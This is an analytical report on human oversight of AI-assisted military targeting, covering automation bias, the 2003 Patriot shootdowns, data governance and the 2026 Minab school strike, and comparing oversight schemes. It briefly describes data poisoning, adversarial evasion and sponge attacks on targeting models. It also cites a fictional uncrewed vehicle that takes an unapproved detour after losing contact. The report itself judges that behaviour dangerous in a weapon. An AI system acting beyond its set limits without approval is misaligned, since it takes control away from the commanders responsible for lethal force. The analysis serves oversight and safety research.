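Time pressure does not always make people rely more on AI. Swaroop and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and others in which people answered first, then saw the AI's advice and could revise. Giving them less time to revise usually made them rely on the advice less. One explanation that fits both results is that hurried people tend to stay with the answer they already have, whether it is their own or a machine's recommendation that they saw first. In targeting, the machine often nominates a target before the operator has formed a view.

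### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both airmen. Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the battery's crew believed it was heading towards them. According to Britain's Ministry of Defence, the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

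The Patriot crew's training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The inquiry found that if they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would have helped even if nobody had used the time to think, because the system would have received new information. But if the object had been a missile, the delay could have killed the crew.

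Several other safeguards had already failed. The Tornado carried an identification friend or foe (IFF) system, which answers coded radio signals to show that an aircraft is friendly. The system probably lost power while appearing to the crew to work normally (FlightGlobal, 2004). The battery was operating autonomously because of the state of its communications equipment. The Ministry of Defence found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the known threat from Iraq, and that the rules of engagement did not do enough to protect friendly aircraft. The defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

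The US investigation concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. It found no negligence (American Forces Press Service, 2004). The crew had therefore destroyed a friendly aircraft even though they supervised the system as their rules required.

Two more incidents followed. On 24 March a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16, whose pilot fired first and disabled the battery, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing*. On 2 April a Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

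The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, later found that Patriot's "operating protocol was largely automatic", a design suited to heavy missile attacks, according to MIT Technology Review. The batteries also had little or no contact with the radar planes that were tracking friendly aircraft. The crews had trained for a faster and more dangerous air war than the one they were in. Iraq launched only a few ballistic missiles, and its jets never counter-attacked, according to The National Interest's *Fact*.

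This mismatch affects how much anyone should trust an alarm. Suppose 10,000 friendly flights and ten enemy missiles pass a battery. The computer identifies every missile but also mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile. It raises 20 alarms, and ten of them are for friendly aircraft. So when real attacks are rare, half of a system's alarms can be false even if it correctly identifies 99.9 per cent of friendly aircraft. A crew with one minute can't work this out, so commanders need to adjust the criteria and firing rules beforehand.

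After the shootdowns, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic mode. That put a person back into decisions the machine would otherwise have made alone, but it would not have helped in the Tornado case, where the crew already had to decide. The Army's air-defence chief, Major General Michael Vane, was more worried about the operators' "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*. At his request, the Army Research Laboratory began studying the crews' performance in 2004.

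Teaching crews to distrust their equipment would not have fully solved the problem either. In 1988 the US warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues say the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the plane as an airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. In the other case, the crew accepted a wrong one. An independent source of information that they could check in the time they had could have helped both crews.

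### Does AI give commanders more time to think?

Supporters of military AI often argue that software can take over slow, routine work and leave people more time for judgement. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* quotes a related claim by Kathleen Hicks, then US deputy secretary of defence, that AI can make commanders' decisions faster and better.

Automation could give analysts more time to think about each target. By Drew Cukor's ratio, they spent only three minutes of a 100-minute job on analysis. If software did all the collecting, they could spend the full 100 minutes analysing each target, or handle about 33 times as many targets at three minutes each. They could also handle ten times as many targets and spend ten minutes on each, more than three times as long as before. Whether they get more time to think depends on how many additional targets the commander wants.

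Some evidence supports the hopeful view. When the alien experiment had no timer, people with AI worked slightly faster than those without it and scored 0.77 instead of 0.66. The AI's recommendations averaged 0.70, so the people using it improved on its advice. Even under time pressure, those who were less inclined to accept bad advice outscored both the AI and the people working alone.

AI can also supply information that would otherwise come too late. In *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe a hypothetical target that is about to move. The software rechecks the weapons within reach, finds that the only suitable bomb has a larger blast radius, and produces a new estimate of civilian harm. The commander and a legal adviser can then weigh the risk to civilians against the risk that the target escapes. If that estimate took an hour by hand, they might have to decide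 without it.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways nevertheless criticise these systems, arguing that AI increases the pace and scale of decisions and produces recommendations that people struggle to verify under time pressure. Extra minutes spent comparing the options on a ranked list would also not reveal one that the software had left out.

People who have worked under time pressure may not slow down when it ends. In the first experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 participants alternated between five-minute blocks with and without a timer. Once they had worked with the timer, they stayed fast without it. They were solving puzzles for pay, whereas military staff are trained and make decisions about lives. Still, a unit that learns to approve targets quickly during a crisis may well keep doing so when it has more time.

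Some Israeli officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each target in Gaza, although Kahn and colleagues consider early accounts of checks lasting only seconds probably incorrect. US officials have published no review times for the Iran campaign. Without such records, there is no good evidence that people used the time AI saved to deliberate. A force could test this by comparing how long reviewers spent on each target, and what share they rejected, before and after it introduced the software.

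More time or better information doesn't guarantee better judgement. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues gave AI predictions to some of 227 professional radiologists and found no improvement in average performance. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with plenty of time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone. Under time pressure, they followed it and did as well or better.

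Rice and Keller's result strongly supports following a machine quickly when its reliability is well established. A defence against incoming rockets may meet that condition if the force has tested it against the same type of rocket. Reliability is harder to establish for software that nominates people or buildings as targets, because the enemy tries to deceive it, conditions change, and the force may never learn which of the dead were civilians. In these cases reviewers need time to look for evidence that the software missed.

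### What training and interface design can change

A simple interface change is to make people record their own answer before they see the machine's. In the alien experiment, answering first under time pressure was associated with people accepting less of the bad advice, 44 per cent rather than 59. It took 14 seconds longer per puzzle, and average scores were about the same. Swaroop and colleagues found that, for the half of participants who relied on the AI most, answering first raised scores on hard puzzles under time pressure from 55 to 70 per cent. The other half mostly just became slower, so a force might reserve the extra step for hard cases or for reviewers who rarely disagree with the software.

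The delay adds about a third to the time each decision takes. If the same proportion applied to the 20 reviewers with 1,000 targets, each review would take about 19 minutes instead of 14.4, and the force would need 27 people to finish in the same time. It is also hard to get an independent answer, because an analyst who opens a list of suspected depots already knows how the software has classified each building. The force would have to mix in buildings that the software had not picked and hide which were which.

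Explanations help if people can check them quickly. In the alien experiment, the AI named one symptom that supported its choice, and participants could compare it with the rules on the screen. An analyst could similarly check a dated photograph of a warehouse, but not a confidence score of 94 per cent. A review by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently. Explanations that were too simple or took too much effort to follow could increase misplaced trust.

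Telling people how well a system has performed also changes their behaviour. West Point cadets switched answers nearly twice as often when the instructions said that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing. This information did not help them spot bad advice, because the experimenters had chosen at random whether each recommendation was right. In a real unit, a test record is useful only if the tests resemble the conditions in which people will use the system.

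Kahn and colleagues report a finding by Lyell and Coiera that people make more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. A reviewer who has seen 500 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to check the next one closely. More reliable software could therefore reduce the total number of mistakes while making the remaining ones harder for people to catch.

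Skill in the underlying task seems to offer some protection. The pathologists with more experience and more confidence in their unaided judgement relied less on the AI. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that repeatedly deferring to AI may erode such skill. If so, analysts need regular practice at assessing targets without AI, which takes up some of the time the software saves.

A short introduction to AI might not be enough and could even backfire. In the nine-country survey, people with a moderate AI background followed AI advice more readily than those with almost none, and only those with the most background followed it less. The survey compared different people and did not track anyone through a course, so it suggests a risk but does not show that a short course would make people rely more on AI.

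*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) recommends changing training, design and organisational processes together. The Tornado case shows why training alone may fail. The Patriot crew had completed their training, which had taught them to fire early and trust the system.

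## Can rules about data keep fast decisions sound?

Even a skilled reviewer with plenty of time can approve a bad target if the record on the screen is wrong. Data governance gives a force ways to correct such records, or hold them back, before anyone acts on them. This matters more as throughput rises, because a fast process can repeat a data error many times before anyone notices. As a rough estimate:

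wrong strikes before discovery = strikes per day × days until discovery × share of wrong records

Suppose that 1 per cent of the sites in a target database have changed use since someone entered them, and that a force takes a week to learn that it has hit the wrong place. In that week, it would expect 0.7 wrong strikes if it made ten strikes a day, and 70 if it made 1,000 a day.

Correcting the database lowers the share of wrong records. A rule can also hold any record that fails a test, such as one whose latest photograph is more than a year old, until an analyst has checked the site again. If 50 records out of 1,000 fail and each new check takes two hours, the checks take analysts 100 hours, or about 13 eight-hour shifts, while the other 950 targets move on without delay.

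### What data rules would require

In *Bytes and Battles* (2024), a paper from the Canadian think tank CIGI, Yasmin Afina and Sarah Grand-Clément argue that discussions of military AI have focused on the systems and neglected the data behind them. To make data traceable, they propose 12 questions, including who collected it, why and how, who has processed it since, and who owns it. In the warehouse example, the answers might show that the claim about artillery shells came from an anonymous social media post and not from a drone.

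The origins of data are hard to trace when a force buys it or copies it from the internet. The US company Clearview AI reportedly gave Ukraine's armed forces a facial recognition system trained on more than two billion images from VKontakte, a Russian social network. A soldier using such a system can't easily tell who uploaded a picture or whether the name attached to it is right.

None of the 12 questions concerns when someone last checked the data. The paper does recommend ongoing upkeep, which it calls data hygiene, and an expiry date on each record would provide a specific test of whether that was being done. The date could depend on how quickly a type of site changes. A force might accept a two-year-old photograph of a runway but want one from the same week for a rented warehouse. After the expiry date, the software would block the record until an analyst had looked at newer evidence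 and signed off on it.

A list of protected sites, such as schools, hospitals and embassies, can catch a mistake even when nobody doubts the target. Software compares the coordinates of each nominated target with the list and raises an alarm if they match a protected site or are too close to one. US targeting doctrine already provides for a no-strike list, but any such list must also be kept up to date. In 1999 US forces bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because of flawed intelligence, killing three Chinese citizens. According to TRT World, George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that database maintenance was a basic part of intelligence work and had suffered because staff had too much work.

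Accurate target records do not help much if the AI model that reads new images has learned from unsuitable examples. CIGI describes a 2020 case in which a Google image service labelled a thermometer as a gun in a dark-skinned hand and as electronic in a fair-skinned hand. Similarly, a model trained where only fighters carry weapons could misjudge civilians in a region where civilians customarily carry them. Persi Paoli and colleagues warn that a system that passes tests in a desert may not work as well in snow.

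A rule on representative data would therefore require test examples from the area where the force will use the system, and new tests when conditions change. Suitable military examples are often scarce. Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic data, but a simulated street may lack the details that cause the system to make mistakes in a real one.

Access control limits who can add, change or delete a record. It also makes data poisoning harder. In this attack, an enemy slips false examples into the training data so that the model learns the wrong patterns. Access control does not protect against adversarial evasion, in which the enemy manipulates what the sensors pick up, perhaps with a pattern on a truck's roof that the model misreads. Persi Paoli and colleagues also describe sponge attacks, which flood a system with more legitimate-looking data than it can process. A force that has cut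 its staff because the software is fast would be especially vulnerable to sponge attacks.

Under strict access control, the person who notices an error may not be able to correct it. One compromise is to let many people flag a record but only a few change it.

Finally, a log can record which version of the data people saw, what warnings appeared and who overrode them. Persi Paoli and colleagues link such documentation to states' duty to investigate alleged breaches of international humanitarian law. A log comes too late to prevent the first error, but staff who read it promptly can find other targets that depend on the same faulty source.

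Armed forces have adopted some of these measures, mostly as general principles. CIGI compares the published data strategies of Canada (2019), the United Kingdom (2021), the Netherlands and the United States (both 2023), which share commitments to security, accessibility and trustworthy data. Under the British strategy, all personnel should follow standards for handling data from its creation to its deletion. The Netherlands and the United States acknowledge in their strategies that they still need policies on some practices, such as labelling. The principles CIGI lists do not include a test that data must pass before an attack.

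Civilian law is more specific. An article of the European Union's AI Act covers how developers of high-risk systems prepare data and check it for bias, but the act generally exempts military uses.

The US military already had something close to an expiry rule. Its target databases warned users when intelligence was too old to rely on. The strike on a school in Minab shows that the effectiveness of such a warning depends heavily on what happens after it.

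### The strike on the school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) identifies the weapon as a Tomahawk cruise missile. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military. According to Just Security, the United States is the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks.

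Amnesty International (2026) found that the attack directly struck the school and 12 structures in the neighbouring compound. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* also concludes from the early investigations that a precision strike targeted the school itself. When a missile hits its intended coordinates, it raises questions about the data used to choose them rather than about the weapon.

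Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian deaths in war, has identified by name at least 157 people who died, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, while in April the prosecutor in Minab put the total at 156. The school had begun sending children home because the war had started, but many parents had half an hour or less to collect them.

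The school and the base had once shared a site, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. In a satellite image from December 2025, people appear to be playing in the schoolyard. 袁 (2026) reports these details in *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告*, which summarises CNN's account of the satellite images for the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

According to The Decoder, which draws on the Los Angeles Times, at least one US analyst flagged the changes in 2019, but in a digital intelligence tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry.

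In July 2026 three sources told CNN about warnings in the Pentagon's target-development platform. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the platform contained repeated alerts to verify old intelligence again, and officials bypassed them for "expediency". 袁, relaying the same report, writes that Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Analysts first updated the entries for missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that seemed the most immediate threat. When the war started, many lower-priority entries were still out of date, including the one that covered the school.

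Accounts of AI's part in this differ. Klare (2026) reports in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that staff used Maven to identify high-priority targets in the campaign. Air Force Times reported that more than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target. Officials told The New York Times (2026) that month that the error was unlikely to have come from new technology. The sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed.

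In September, US press reports said that Pentagon investigators had attributed the attack on an Iranian primary school to flawed intelligence, old imagery and over-reliance on AI. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary from China's state broadcaster, says that some staff at US Central Command had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. A spokesperson for Palantir, Maven's main contractor, replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence.

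These accounts may all be true. The military label came from an old database entry, which a staff without AI could also have used. Some people may then have skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it, which would be automation bias. Nothing published so far shows that AI picked the school.

The United States has said little officially. Within a week, the first two stages of the military's damage assessment indicated that US forces had hit the school, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). By early July, nobody had ordered the usual third stage, in which analysts review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. A separate investigation gave its findings to Central Command in April. One US official told CNN that this investigation replaced the third stage, and that the command needed more time because the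 failures went back years.

In July, members of Congress demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the strike on a school in Iran (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, CCTV reported that the United States had still not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. Most of what is known about the causes comes from anonymous officials.

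### Which rule might have stopped the strike?

If the press reports are right, there were at least four points before the launch at which a data rule could have helped.

| Step | What reportedly happened | Rule that might have helped | How the rule could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database upkeep, from 2016 | The site kept its military label after the fence went up | An expiry date that triggers a new check | A hurried analyst renews the entry without looking closely |
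| Analyst's note, 2019 | The note stayed in a tool with no link to the target database | A recorded change of use automatically suspends the target | A mistaken note shields a real military site |
| Preparing the strike list, early 2026 | Officials bypassed warnings about old intelligence | The software blocks expired entries instead of only warning about them | Commanders grant themselves a general exemption |
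| Final check before launch | It is unclear whether anyone compared new images with old ones | A required comparison with a recent image and a list of schools | No recent image is available, or the list is incomplete |

A block at the strike-list stage looks like the best candidate, because it would have worked even if nobody involved knew about the school. The platform already had alerts about old intelligence, but people could proceed despite them. With a block, someone would have had to examine the site again or take it off the list.

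The new check would also have to be good. The Decoder cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dates from around 2019, after the fence went up and at about the time the analyst noticed the changes, so it may already have shown a school. In that case, an expiry date would have helped only if the new check made people compare images and ask what had changed. Semafor observes that reviewers who did not compare current images with older ones had little reason to doubt that the area was military.

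A list of protected sites could have raised the missing doubt about the target. According to Livingstone, the school had a website and was active on social media. Staff compiling a list of Iranian schools from public sources would have had a good chance of finding it, and software could then have matched its location with the target's coordinates. This check would not have required the analyst's note or a new satellite image, but it would miss schools with no online presence.

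Defences against data poisoning and more representative training data would probably have made no difference, because the reported causes do not include tampering or a badly trained model.

The military itself had ranked the entries that analysts left until last as less urgent. This weakens an objection commanders might raise, that a block would have taken too many targets off the list on the first day of a war, when surprise matters most. Buildings also stay where they are, so a day's delay usually matters less than it would with a missile launcher. The delay would matter more if people or equipment were likely to leave the building once the war began.

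The block would still need an override, because a force may need to act on old information in an emergency. The override could apply to one target at a time and require a named senior officer to give a written reason. If 300 entries had expired and each override took the officer ten minutes, overriding them all would take 50 hours, so assigning analysts to check the sites would be easier. If the officer could lift the block for the whole list with one click, the rule would be little better than a warning.

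The confusion over Maven suggests a simpler remedy, which is to make clear who is responsible for catching old data. Some staff reportedly thought the software would do this, while the supplier said that was not the software's job. CIGI recommends writing data governance into supplier contracts and making named people responsible for data, such as a chief AI data officer. A contract could specify whether the software checks the age of each entry, and the screen could tell users when it does not.

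Other users of the same database also needed to know what the military learned from the strike. According to CNN's sources, Central Command shared what investigators had learned from interviews with only a handful of officers, although commanders still attacking Iran could have used it to avoid mistakes. An investigation may need to protect witnesses and evidence, but the command could have circulated a short notice about the type of database error without releasing any testimony.

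### Better data can also speed up targeting

Supporters of military AI also want better data, partly because it would make their systems faster. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider access to data a bigger obstacle than writing software. They want the Pentagon to make data digitally available first, and to send data and evaluation teams to its major commands. A January 2026 memorandum has already given the Pentagon's chief digital and AI office the authority to do so.

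The finding rests on two case studies, one of ammunition resupply and one of air planning, and target selection is only one stage of air planning. It still seriously challenges the idea that data governance restrains speed, because a shared, well-kept database that helps an analyst spot a school also helps a staff nominate more targets.

Suppose better data reduces the share of wrong targets from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent and lets a force strike 1,000 targets a day instead of 100. Each strike is a quarter as likely to be a mistake, but the number of wrong targets rises from two a day to five. To keep that number from growing, the error rate has to fall by at least the same factor as the number of targets rises.

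Supporters could reply that the error rate is the fairer measure, since a force that attacks more targets per day may finish the war sooner. They would need evidence on both accuracy and the length of wars. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) argues that no evidence shows Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. A rise in deaths after a force adopts AI does not prove that AI caused it, because one campaign may involve more bombs or more crowded cities than another. But the same uncertainty means nobody can assume that faster targeting has become safer.

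A force can set conditions when it opens up its data. For example, it could refuse to connect a unit's spreadsheet to the shared system until every entry has a date, a source and a person responsible for it. Staff would get the data sooner, and the software would have the information to block old entries. In Minab, a link between the analyst's tool and the target database would have saved people from searching two systems, and it could have taken the school off the list.

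This works only if commanders accept that some targets must wait. CIGI acknowledges that the need to act in time may compete with data rules during an operation, and calls for research on whether forces can follow them. The paper also questions whether staff clean and label incoming data at all when they must work fast. Reports about Minab suggest that the pressure is greatest at the start of a war, when the list of targets is longest and many entries have gone unchecked for years.

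Data rules also do not limit how quickly a force can process targets once its records are in order, so a force with excellent data would still need enough reviewers or a cap on targets.

### What accurate data cannot decide

A database may correctly describe a building or a person and still leave open whether an attack would be lawful. CIGI gives the example of Diia, a Ukrainian government app that lets people report the movements of Russian troops. Some argue that civilians who use it this way could lose their protection from attack, because they may count as taking a direct part in hostilities. A record might show who sent a report and when, but lawyers would still disagree about whether sending it counted as direct participation.

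Amnesty International says the United States broke international humanitarian law in Minab by failing to take all feasible precautions. The Asser Institute also sees an apparent failure to verify the target, but explains that a war crime requires more, such as a wilful or indiscriminate attack on civilians. What commanders knew therefore matters a great deal, and a log of who bypassed a warning, and when, would help investigators establish it.

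Even a lawful strike based on accurate data can be a mistake. It may anger a government whose support a peace settlement needs, or turn local people against the troops who rely on them for information. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes how, under British targeting doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully carry out a strike, and a policy adviser considers whether it should. No fixed rule can settle the policy adviser's question, and the answer may change from one day to the next.

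Data rules can at least ensure that the advisers start from the right facts, which they apparently did not have in Minab. The advisers still need time and authority to use those facts. Summers wants allied governments to agree which judgements should stay with humans before they fully integrate AI into targeting, and to use AI to improve oversight too.

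## Where in the decision cycle can human oversight still work?

Accurate records are of little use if nobody has the time or authority to act on them. Officers, researchers and campaigners have proposed seven main oversight arrangements, which differ mostly in when a person steps in. That timing affects how much the person can know and whether a refusal can still change the outcome.

| Arrangement | When the person acts | What they know | How long they have | Can they refuse? |
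|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each strike | Just before the attack | The target and the evidence on the screen | Seconds to hours, depending on the queue | Yes, and nothing happens until they agree |
| Supervision with a veto | While the system carries out the attack | The system's current picture | Until the weapon hits or loses contact | Yes, if they notice the problem in time |
| Pre-set limits | Before the system starts | A forecast of what the system will meet | Hours or days | They can refuse the mission, but not a single strike within the limits |
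| Review tiered by stakes | After someone has sorted the cases | More about hard cases than simple ones | A few minutes for simple cases, longer for hard ones | Yes |
| Cap on throughput | A commander sets the cap, then reviewers approve each target | The evidence on the screen and anything else they have time to find | A guaranteed minimum per target | Yes |
| Required pause | Between the recommendation and the attack | Whatever they can take in during the pause | A fixed minimum, such as five seconds | Yes, if they can find a reason in time |
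| Choices built into planning | While staff design and configure the software | Goals, law and policy, but not the individual target | Weeks or months | They can rule out kinds of action, but not single strikes |

Oversight has to be designed for the busiest days. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 Iran campaign, but averaged about 340 a day over the first 38 days. The 20 reviewers in the hypothetical unit have 14,400 minutes of review time a day between them. With 340 recommendations a day, they would have 42 minutes for each, about twice the 20 minutes a careful check takes. With 1,000, they would have about 14 minutes for each, which is too little.

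### Approving or vetoing each strike

If a person must approve each strike, unreviewed targets wait, but if a person can only veto strikes, attacks on those targets go ahead. At 20 minutes per target, the unit leaves 280 targets a day unreviewed, and with only a veto it would attack all of them.

A supervisor with a veto also cannot control the pace. If 100 recommendations reach 20 supervisors within ten minutes, each supervisor has five to assess and two minutes for each. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) concludes that this kind of supervision fails under realistic conditions, because machines act faster than people can think and operators come to trust them too much. The group would still exempt defences against incoming rockets from its proposed rules. A veto makes the most sense there, because failing to fire can be the more dangerous mistake.

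Requiring human approval can also leave too little time for judgment. An article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional discussion forum, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an allied country's AI. Allied analysts whom the commander has never met spent 16 hours studying the target's pattern of life. The legal officer has 30 seconds to give advice. The article suggests five questions for that officer, such as whether the target is lawful on evidence that does not come from the AI. That would leave six seconds for each question and its answer, so the staff would need to settle most of them before the recommendation reaches the commander.

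The article ends by reminding officers that they can say no, but refusing may be risky for them. Amoroso and colleagues point out that an operator who overrides the software takes the blame if the override goes wrong, while one who accepts bad advice can blame the software. They also quote an Israeli source who said staff were judged by how many targets they generated. A commander who wants officers to refuse when they should would have to stop rewarding approvals, and could review a sample of both approvals and refusals.

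Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the think tank IAPS, want people to review each AI-generated target carefully at every stage of the targeting cycle. If that meant three 20-minute reviews per target, the unit would need 84 reviewers. Its existing 20 would have less than five minutes for each review. Repeated checks could catch changes between stages, but to keep them careful the unit would have to handle far fewer targets or hire many more reviewers.

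### Setting limits before the system starts

Pre-set limits can reduce the reviewers' workload before the day begins. Amoroso and colleagues draw on a 2021 position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which says human control of autonomous weapons requires limits on the duration, scope and scale of their use. If a commander excludes two towns from the area of operations and this removes 280 recommendations, the reviewers have exactly 20 minutes for each of the remaining 720. With an autonomous weapon there may be no later review, in which case human control depends entirely on the limits.

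In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) build a wider model on this idea. They start from mission command, in which a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and within what bounds, then leaves the method to them. They would extend this practice to machines, partly because continuous supervision needs a radio link that an enemy can jam.

Their fictional example is an uncrewed vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to favour concealment over speed and to report, with a recommendation, any change of route that adds more than 5 per cent to the journey. Dust forces the vehicle to slow down, which adds 2 to 3 per cent, so it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only workable detour adds 7 per cent. The vehicle sends a message, but the message does not arrive, and the vehicle takes the detour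 anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is partway through it.

Hepworth and colleagues present this as good initiative, and it probably is for an ambulance. The same behaviour would be dangerous in a weapon, because if a drone loses contact and attacks something outside its limits, later approval cannot undo the attack. A safer rule for weapons would be to hold fire whenever a target falls outside the limits and nobody is available to ask, even though some legitimate targets would escape.

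The example also cannot show that machines are ready for this role, because Hepworth and colleagues wrote the vehicle's behaviour themselves. They use it to revise Bunker's earlier assessment of whether six principles of mission command apply to machines. They change four of the ratings, including the one for understanding the commander's intent, from "yes and no" to "yes". Mutual trust remains a "no". They accept that real use would require turning the commander's intent into a form a machine can act on, and that shared understanding between people and machines is still an open research problem.

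### Capping the number of targets

A cap fixes the minimum review time per target and lets the number of targets vary. With a 20-minute minimum, the unit can approve at most 720 targets a day. If five reviewers fall ill, the maximum drops to 540.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on reviewing AI output where errors have serious consequences, helps explain why a force might need a formal cap on AI output. People remain accountable for mistakes and their capacity to review grows slowly, but without a cap, nothing limits AI output to the amount they can check.

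*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how a limit on reviewers' workload could work for civilian AI agents. An organisation sets a maximum load per reviewer for each risk level and time period. It then tracks measures such as how long cases have been waiting, how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they override the system. When the load exceeds the maximum, the organisation must slow the system, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. In a targeting unit, the software could stop sending new recommendations until the reviewers caught up.

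A minimum review time doesn't guarantee a proper check, because a reviewer could open a file, do something else and approve it 20 minutes later. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends adding known errors to the queue and measuring how many the reviewers catch. If 5 per cent of the 720 daily reviews were tests, the unit would process 684 real targets and 36 planted ones. It would also need a reliable way to keep the planted targets from reaching a weapon.

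The main drawback of a cap is that 280 recommendations wait, and some of those targets will move. Someone must also choose which 280 to leave. If the software does this by ranking the list, the ranking determines which targets people never examine.

### Sorting cases by stakes

In tiered review, reviewers spend less time on simple cases so they have more for hard ones. Suppose the unit classifies 800 cases as simple and spends five minutes on each, then spends 45 minutes on each of the other 200. The simple cases take 4,000 minutes and the hard ones 9,000, so the unit can review all 1,000 with 1,400 minutes to spare.

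This works only if the sorting is right. Moving a case from simple to hard adds 40 minutes, so the spare time covers 35 more hard cases, and the unit would run out of time with 236. Whoever sorts the cases therefore has a reason to call doubtful ones simple.

If 5 per cent of the cases classed as simple are actually hard, 40 targets get five minutes when they needed 45. The school in Minab could easily have been one of them, since its database entry and the base next door both suggested a military site. Sorting cases by the software's confidence could repeat such a mistake. The age of the evidence and the number of people nearby would be better criteria, since both can flag a case even when it looks clear on screen.

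The unit could use its spare time to give 35 randomly chosen simple cases the full 45 minutes. If 40 of the 800 were wrongly sorted, the unit would have about an 83 per cent chance of finding at least one. Finding one would show that the sorting was unreliable, but most of the 40 would go unnoticed.

The Cove's article proposes using the time instead for a second officer, who would have to agree to any AI-recommended strike above a set threshold, such as a high probability of civilian harm. If all 200 hard cases crossed the threshold, the spare 1,400 minutes would give the second officer seven minutes for each. The unit would need more staff to do both this and the random checks.

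*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes letting automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions in civilian systems without a human. A military could do the same when software points a surveillance camera, but not when it launches a strike, because a strike can't be reversed.

Reviewers will probably do some sorting even without a formal rule. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model of people who review AI drafts. In the model, reviewers become more selective about which drafts they check as the queue grows, because every minute spent on one delays the rest. Formal tiers let commanders see and correct choices that tired reviewers would otherwise make on their own.

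### How long should a required pause be?

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule when necessary, and it would not apply to systems that intercept incoming projectiles.

The group chose five seconds as a point between limits drawn from two kinds of research. Studies of drivers taking back control of automated cars suggest that people need about three seconds to gain even a minimal grasp of the situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven. Research on telling friend from foe in combat found that delays of roughly ten seconds in updating positions made identification significantly worse.

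These studies are a weak guide to reviewing targets, because a driver can see the road, but a reviewer may need to find out who is inside a building. The ten-second delay made the information older, so it doesn't show that ten seconds of thinking would do harm.

The five-second pause would hardly matter on the test day. Over 12 hours, 20 reviewers who each approved a target every five seconds could approve 172,800 targets. The 20-second checks reported from Gaza would also meet the minimum. The group says the Patriot operator in the Tornado shootdown had less than ten seconds from detection to impact, but Britain's Ministry of Defence said the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. If the ministry is right, a five-second minimum would have made no difference.

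The rule would stop a force from letting software fire the instant it identifies a target, which is a modest but real limit on autonomous weapons. The group also wants commanders to be able to set longer pauses where many civilians are present. A force could also pause the whole queue after a set number of errors, as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall sharply.

How people use the time also matters. In *The Triage Trap* (2026), Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, suggests hiding the software's confidence score until an analyst has recorded a first judgement. The person authorising the strike would then state in one sentence why this target qualifies at this moment. If each sentence took 30 seconds, 1,000 of them would use about 3.5 per cent of the unit's time. Talbert also wants software to make questioning a target as easy as approving it. People will tend to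 approve if questioning takes five clicks and approving takes one.

Talbert acknowledges that people under pressure may find ways around such steps or complete them without thinking, and would reserve them for decisions with irreversible consequences. Amoroso and colleagues similarly want software to slow people down when they make high-stakes judgements.

### Building human choices into planning

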